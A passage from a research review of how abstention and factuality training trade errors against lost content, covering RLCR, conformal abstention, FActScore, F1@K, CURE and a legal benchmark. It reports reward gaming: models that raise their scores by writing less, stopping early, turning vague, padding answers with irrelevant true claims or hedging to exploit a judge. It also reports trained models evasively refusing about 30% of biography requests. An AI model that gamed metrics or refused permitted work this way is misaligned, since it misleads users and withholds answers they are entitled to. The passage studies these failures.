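A filter beat R-Tuning and UCPO even without accuracy training. Accuracy training followed by a probe filter had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. With a penalty of 1 for a false answer, that difference adds less than 2 points per 100 questions. The filter did better in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, but the two methods were about even on the other two models, where it did better in eight of 18.

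Filtering has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, while the filter could reach any level. Adding a filter to a model already trained to abstain can only lower its coverage, because the filter can't supply an answer when the model has declined to give one.

Accuracy training often made Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals, such as P(True) and semantic entropy, worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer would need to watch for this side effect. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after the training.

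Matching coverage also leaves out the hardest part of using a filter, which is choosing the threshold. Zhang and colleagues moved the threshold until the filter answered the required share of questions. A developer who sets it from a penalty must rely on the calibrated confidence, which was wrong on NQ-Open.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to supply the score itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a training method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

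correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore gains by stating its confidence honestly and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward based on the logarithmic score, another standard measure, also encourages honest confidence but doesn't always favour the likeliest answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose.

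Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with ordinary training for accuracy, RLCR reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3, and lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 24 for the better of two separately trained classifiers. RLCR's ranking of answers hardly deteriorated on these datasets, so the ranking transferred better than the confidence scores, as it did with Terven and colleagues' selector.

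Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with Reinforced Hesitation, their method of training a separate model under each penalty. They trained one RLCR model on the same MATH problems and released its answers only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table gives percentages of all attempts, and the last column is the advantage of penalty training in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty | Threshold | RLCR, correct / wrong | Penalty training, correct / wrong | Difference in score |
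|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 | 88.5 / 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | +18.6 |

Penalty training did better than filtering at every penalty above zero. Mohamadi and colleagues show that the two methods would make the same decisions if they produced the same answers and the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. In practice, RLCR is harder to learn because a model trained for one penalty only has to learn one threshold.

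However, part of the gap comes from using the stated confidence without calibrating it on held-out problems. Raising RLCR's threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 lost about 12 correct answers per error avoided, more than a penalty of 10 justifies. If the threshold had stayed at 0.83, RLCR would have scored about 23 points per 100 problems at that penalty instead of 17, and the gap would have shrunk from 18.6 to about 12. At a penalty of 2, a threshold of 0.50 would have reduced the gap from 4.4 to about 1.2. These estimates are slightly too favourable to RLCR because the thresholds were chosen using the test results, but the researchers also chose their checkpoints on the same problems.

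The conflict with the October 2026 results on factual questions is smaller than it looks. Mohamadi and colleagues' models made up to about 300,000 attempts in training, some 25 times as many as Terven and colleagues' models, and their answers were filtered by stated confidence instead of by a selector or a probe. The strongest reward for abstaining that Zhang and colleagues tried with TruthRL was equivalent to a penalty of only 3, where the MATH results are also fairly close. For penalties in that range, accuracy training followed by a calibrated filter looks like the better default, because one model can serve them all. At a penalty of 10, the only direct comparison favours penalty training, but nobody has yet compared penalty training with a stronger filter.

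### A guarantee on the error rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter that gives some assurance about how many errors will get through, which ordinary calibration does not. The filter builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past cases to limit the error rate on new ones.

The model answers each question several times, and the score of an answer is the number of other answers that agree with it. The developer picks a limit α and tries the filter on n questions with known answers. The threshold is the lowest one for which

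(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the next question as a certain error. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the filter may release at most 49 wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold qualifies for a 5% limit, even if the filter releases no wrong answers.

The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of new questions will receive a wrong answer. It doesn't require calibrated confidence or even a good score, because a poor score leads to more abstention. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the method kept errors within the limit on several sets of questions. On a set with long responses, it also abstained much less than filters based on word probabilities.

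But the limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including unanswered ones, so a filter that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong satisfies a 5% limit, as does one that never answers. Checking whether two answers agree also misses errors that the model repeats. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 20% of SimpleQA questions wrong even after this check, so a filter based on it could meet a 10% limit only by withholding every answer.

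The guarantee also assumes that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, as if someone had shuffled them all together. A change of subject or users breaks this assumption. Terven and colleagues' filters were not conformal, but their results show how error rates can differ between datasets. With the calibrated P(True) filter at a threshold of 0.65, 9% of all TriviaQA questions and 13% of all NQ-Open questions got wrong answers, so a 10% limit that held on the first dataset would have failed on the second.

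The selector's errors stayed at about 7% of all questions on both datasets, which would have satisfied such a limit. But the share of its released answers marked wrong rose from 16% to 46% on NQ-Open. The overall error rate stayed level only because the selector answered far fewer questions on that dataset. A user who reads only the released answers would have noticed a large drop in accuracy that the guaranteed error rate didn't reflect.

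### Incomplete questions in medicine

These differences matter in medicine, where a patient's description may omit the detail that decides the diagnosis. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested models on the original questions and on versions from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most informative clue, each with and without an added option to abstain.

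Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty, not to decide which answers to release. For each question, the method lists enough options to include the right one 90% of the time, so a longer list means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists more than removing the clue did. They conclude that offering abstention makes models more aware of their uncertainty, though the lists may have grown partly because there was one more option to include.

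Accuracy was generally lower when the list was longer, so a filter could release an answer only when the list contains a single option. The 90% guarantee would not necessarily hold for those answers. If 50 of 100 questions have a single-option list and all ten misses are among them, only 80% of the released answers are right.

When the choice was left to the models, they seldom abstained when they should have. Human reviewers examined 49 questions with a clue removed and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. The Qwen models in this check abstained on seven questions, including five of those 38, so they answered 33 that needed more information. The sample is small, and the prompt told the models to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which does not encourage abstention. Putting more examples in the prompt and using step-by-step reasoning made little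 difference, and turning on Qwen's thinking mode slightly reduced abstention.

A hospital's options for adding its own filter depend on what the model's developer discloses. Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't disclose the probabilities behind their answers. A hospital using such a model would have to rely on agreement between repeated answers or on the model's stated confidence, and would need questions from its own patients to calibrate either measure.

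## What is lost in long answers, where doubtful claims can be left out?

A model either answers a short question or withholds its answer. A biography or a legal report contains dozens of claims, so a model can leave out the doubtful ones, stop writing sooner, or replace an exact date with "in the 1950s". None of these counts as a refusal, so researchers have to count the true claims in a text as well as the false ones to measure what is lost.

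### Scoring a text claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later studies build on. It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of a text's atomic facts that the source supports, averaged over all texts.

FActScore tested three systems on writing biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. The score excludes declined prompts, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% while InstructGPT declined 0.5%. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7.

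Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or by writing fewer facts. A biography that says only that somebody was an actor scores 100% if that is true. In all three systems, facts near the end of a text were less often right than those near the beginning, so a model can also raise its score by stopping early, even if it can't tell which of its claims are doubtful.

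Vagueness is harder to detect. FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so "born in the 1950s" counts for as much as the exact date and is much more likely to be right. A model that makes its claims vaguer can therefore raise its share of true claims without making fewer claims, even though the reader learns less. VeriScore, a later method that most of the studies below use, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with a web search, so a sentence too vague to verify isn't scored.

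### How K sets the price of an omission

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, the 2024 paper that introduced the LongFact questions, proposed a score that also rewards content. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formula. If a text makes T claims and S of them have support, then

precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

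An answer counts as complete once it contains K true claims, and true claims beyond K don't increase recall. Suppose a model writes 20 claims, 16 of them true, and then cuts the text to 12 claims, all true. It has removed four true claims along with the four false ones.

| Version | Claims | True | Precision | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 15 | F1 at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
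| Shortened text | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

At K = 20, the cut lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.75. At K = 10, it raises the score from 0.89 to 1.00, because 12 true claims are more than the 10 needed. At K = 15, the two versions score the same.

K also determines how sure a model should be before it includes a claim. While a text has fewer than K true claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being true is above half the current score, or S/(T + K). The same rule applies to guesses under SimpleQA's F-score. For the full text at K = 20, this threshold is 0.40, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 0.67. Once the text has K true claims, only precision can improve, so a new claim must be at least about as reliable as those already there. At K = 10, that puts the threshold at about 0.80, equivalent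 to a penalty of 4.

At K = 100, the value used in the training method FactAlign, adding any claim with more than about a 13% chance of being true would improve the full text's score. The choice of K in a study that reports F1@K therefore determines how heavily omissions are penalised, whether or not its authors think of K in that way.

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the models' answers to each set of questions, so a model's F1@K score depends on which other models it is compared with. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the comparison models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, object that K is "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims directly. Reporting the number seems better because readers can then decide how much weight to give it.

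### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning to write long factual answers. Their reward has three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

These reward precision, detail and relevance, and the weights λ and μ control detail and relevance. The judge in training was the original Llama model, which wrote its own answer and then compared it with the trained model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The last column is the net score at a penalty of 1 per unsupported claim, calculated from the previous two columns.

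| Reward | Precision | Win rate | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 50.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 43.5% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 19.9 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 27.8 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
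| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 45.7% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 27.2 |

When trained for precision and detail but not relevance, the model gave more accurate and more detailed answers than the original model, but less helpful ones. It had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. It added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

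The two rewards with the best net scores in claims also have two of the three lowest win rates. A penalty on false claims therefore doesn't protect the reader if the model can make up the lost points by adding true claims the reader didn't ask for.

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. In the table, however, the precision-only model made 30.0 supported claims per answer, up from 23.5. Part of the reason may be the 1 in the denominator of S/(T + 1). An answer with a single true claim scores 0.50 and an answer with nineteen scores 0.95, so, as Amatya and colleagues point out, the term still favours longer answers at the same precision.

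Omission did appear before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The win rate was 51.0%, so the judge did not penalise the loss of a quarter of the supported claims. Either those claims were of little use, or comparing whole answers doesn't reveal what is missing.

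Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and got much weaker results. Precision rose by one to three points, and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. They ran only a tenth of the original training, so this doesn't refute the published result. None of five methods for making models more factual substantially improved on the untrained model when evaluated on the same test.

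Their common test also shows that precision can be misleading. FAITH, a method trained on short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies were one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, FAITH's F1@20 was 0.04 and the untrained model's was 0.33. On another set of questions, FAITH's precision was 10% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78% if they were excluded.

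Every model that answered at length often included true but irrelevant claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. These reductions are upper limits, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

### When one false claim forfeits the reward

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward to train two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested stated confidence.) An answer earned 1 if all its claims had support and 0 otherwise. The judge deducted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information.

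This rule strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, five claims are all right 77% of the time and twenty claims 36% of the time. Even after the full deduction for thin content, the five-claim answer scores 0.57 on average, compared with 0.36 for a rich answer with twenty claims. An answer with no claims also meets the condition. If it scored 0.8 after the deduction, each claim in the rich answer would need about a 99% chance of being right for that answer to match it on average.

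The next table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after training, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. Here, FActScore refers to biographies, LongFact to broad factual questions, and FACTS Grounding to questions about a supplied document. The final column shows how many supported claims the model would lose for each unsupported claim it removed if it deleted claims at random.

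| Model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported claims lost per unsupported one avoided | Same ratio at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | none lost | 0.4 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MiMo, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
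| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training removed false claims with almost no loss of true ones. On LongFact, where 85–90% of the original claims were true, training removed two to three supported claims for each unsupported one. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the original LongFact answers were better. Precision rose on all three tests, so precision alone would not have shown this difference. The FActScore and LongFact tests had only 100 questions each, so the ratios are approximate.

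Some of the loss came from outright refusals. In a manual check, Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests for biographies. Because an answer without claims counted as fully correct, refusals could account for about 30 of the 44 percentage points in Qwen's share of fully correct biographies.

The researchers call the shorter answers evasive, and they tried two other ways to restore detail. Rewarding the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's didn't add many claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. Rewarding the model for the number of claims it made relative to the original answer made it write more, but this version was the least accurate on all three tests.

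### Charging for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, vary the price of a false claim directly. Their system, CURE, writes out a list of claims with a confidence figure for each, and a prompt then turns the list into an answer. The reward adds up

z − ε

over all the claims, where z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and ε is a fixed charge per claim. This is the scaling that Terven and colleagues used for short answers, so the charge is the confidence threshold for including a claim. The value used in the main experiments, 0.6, is equivalent to an error penalty of 1.5. At ε = 1 the equivalent penalty is infinite, and even a claim that is certainly true adds nothing.

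The results match this arithmetic. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall, while a penalty of 1.0 made the model conservative and reduced recall. Recall here means how many of the reference claims supplied with the questions the answers cover, which is a better test of omission than an assumed K.

With a penalty of 0.6, training raised the accuracy of claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Liu and Wang describe recall as competitive with the untrained model's. The accuracies aren't quite comparable, because they checked the claims CURE itself listed but extracted the untrained model's claims from its text.

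CURE learns to state its confidence before it learns to be more accurate. A larger model corrects the confidence figures in a draft without changing the claims, and CURE learns to prefer the corrected version. The reward for true claims applies only after this step, and it doesn't affect the words that express confidence. When the researchers combined both aims in one reward, about 95% of the confidence figures ended up above 0.9.

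A developer can then choose a second threshold after training, drop the claims below it and print the confidence beside the rest. Readers can check a claim marked "0.6" instead of never seeing it. But the confidence scores rank claims only moderately well. A true claim had higher confidence than a false one about 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the learned selector that Terven and colleagues tested on short answers. Raising the threshold will therefore remove many true claims along with the false ones.

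True claims may also be lost because the automatic checker labels them the same as false ones when its search finds no support for them. In a review of 300 claims by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which two human reviewers agreed. Models trained with such a checker lose points for some true statements, probably most often about obscure subjects, and may learn to leave them out.

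### Dropping a claim or dropping the answer

Leaving out doubtful claims usually preserves more information than refusing the whole question. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) marked each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on the share of its claims that a web search supported. GPT-5 then removed or toned down whatever the final answer had taken from unreliable steps, and the researchers trained models on the edited answers.

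Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged an F1 score of 65.6 across five sets of questions. Training on the edited answers raised it to 69.1, while a method that made the model decline whole questions lowered it to 30.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 61.5, 71.8 and 24.2.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to abstention, because F1 gives a refusal zero however many errors it avoided. A fixed penalty per false claim would be a fairer test. In a sample of 1,000 answers, an average of 68% of claims were supported before editing and 80% afterwards. If a supported claim earns one point and a blank earns zero, the unedited answers score better than a blank on average up to a penalty of about 2.1 points, and the edited ones up to about 4. At moderate penalties, refusing these questions outright would therefore have discarded answers worth having, even before editing.

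### Hedging every claim

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and qualify it. This is useful if the qualification distinguishes doubtful claims from safe ones, but if the model writes "possibly" everywhere, readers cannot tell which claims to check.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to describe images, has a safeguard against this. Its reward compares the claims in different captions, and a model could exploit the judge by hedging most of its claims. The safeguard multiplies the reward by

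exp(−c × max(0, hedges − free hedges)),

where c sets how fast the reward shrinks. The number of free hedges depends on the caption's length. At the typical 150 to 300 words, a model can hedge one to three times without losing anything. The quota permits ordinary uncertainty, but it counts hedges without asking whether they were justified. A model that is honestly unsure about five details would lose reward for saying so, and omitting those details would avoid the deduction.

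*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that simply deducting points for hallucinations encourages models to exploit the reward in long answers. The model's developers vary the deduction according to how well the answer performs the medical task. This presumably keeps a weak model from learning to say little before it has learned to be useful. Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar reason for delaying the penalty in their medical model.

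### No credit for a material hallucination

A legal benchmark has the strictest scoring rule for finished work. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, wrote 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, such as reporting which clauses in a set of contracts a takeover would trigger. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the first version, released in July, gave credit only if a report met every criterion in the task's marking scheme. Claude Fable 5 led with full marks on 14.2% of tasks, although it met 93.6% of the individual criteria.

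Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check of every report against the source documents. A report with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, scores zero even if it meets every criterion. Minor errors don't affect the headline score. Three language models act as judges. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which reports lawyers preferred.

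Under this rule, an answer that omits a required point scores zero, so the model should include its best guess at every required point, however unsure it is. The implied confidence threshold for these points is 0. Including a point that the marking scheme doesn't require can only lose credit, so the threshold for those points is 1. Material that would help a client but isn't in the marking scheme is therefore the most likely to be left out. The rule also gives an answer with one material hallucination the same score as an answer with ten.

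Six entries from the leaderboard, which includes models released up to November 2026, show how much the check matters:

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
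| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task and ranked tenth. OpenAI's Astra for Law, which can search a legal index, met slightly fewer criteria and came first. It averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, so at most about four of its 120 reports can have lost credit because of them. Its other failed reports missed at least one criterion.

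At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had twice as many material hallucinations as at medium effort, but it met more criteria and scored nearly twice as high. This suggests that, under this rule, answers lose far more credit for missing content than for false content when errors are this rare.

The leaderboard doesn't compare the same model with and without the hallucination check, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable. So we can't attribute the low error rates of OpenAI's models to the new rule. To test whether the rule makes models leave out useful material, someone would have to give the same models the same tasks, state the rule in only half the prompts, and count the correct points in each report, including those outside the marking scheme.
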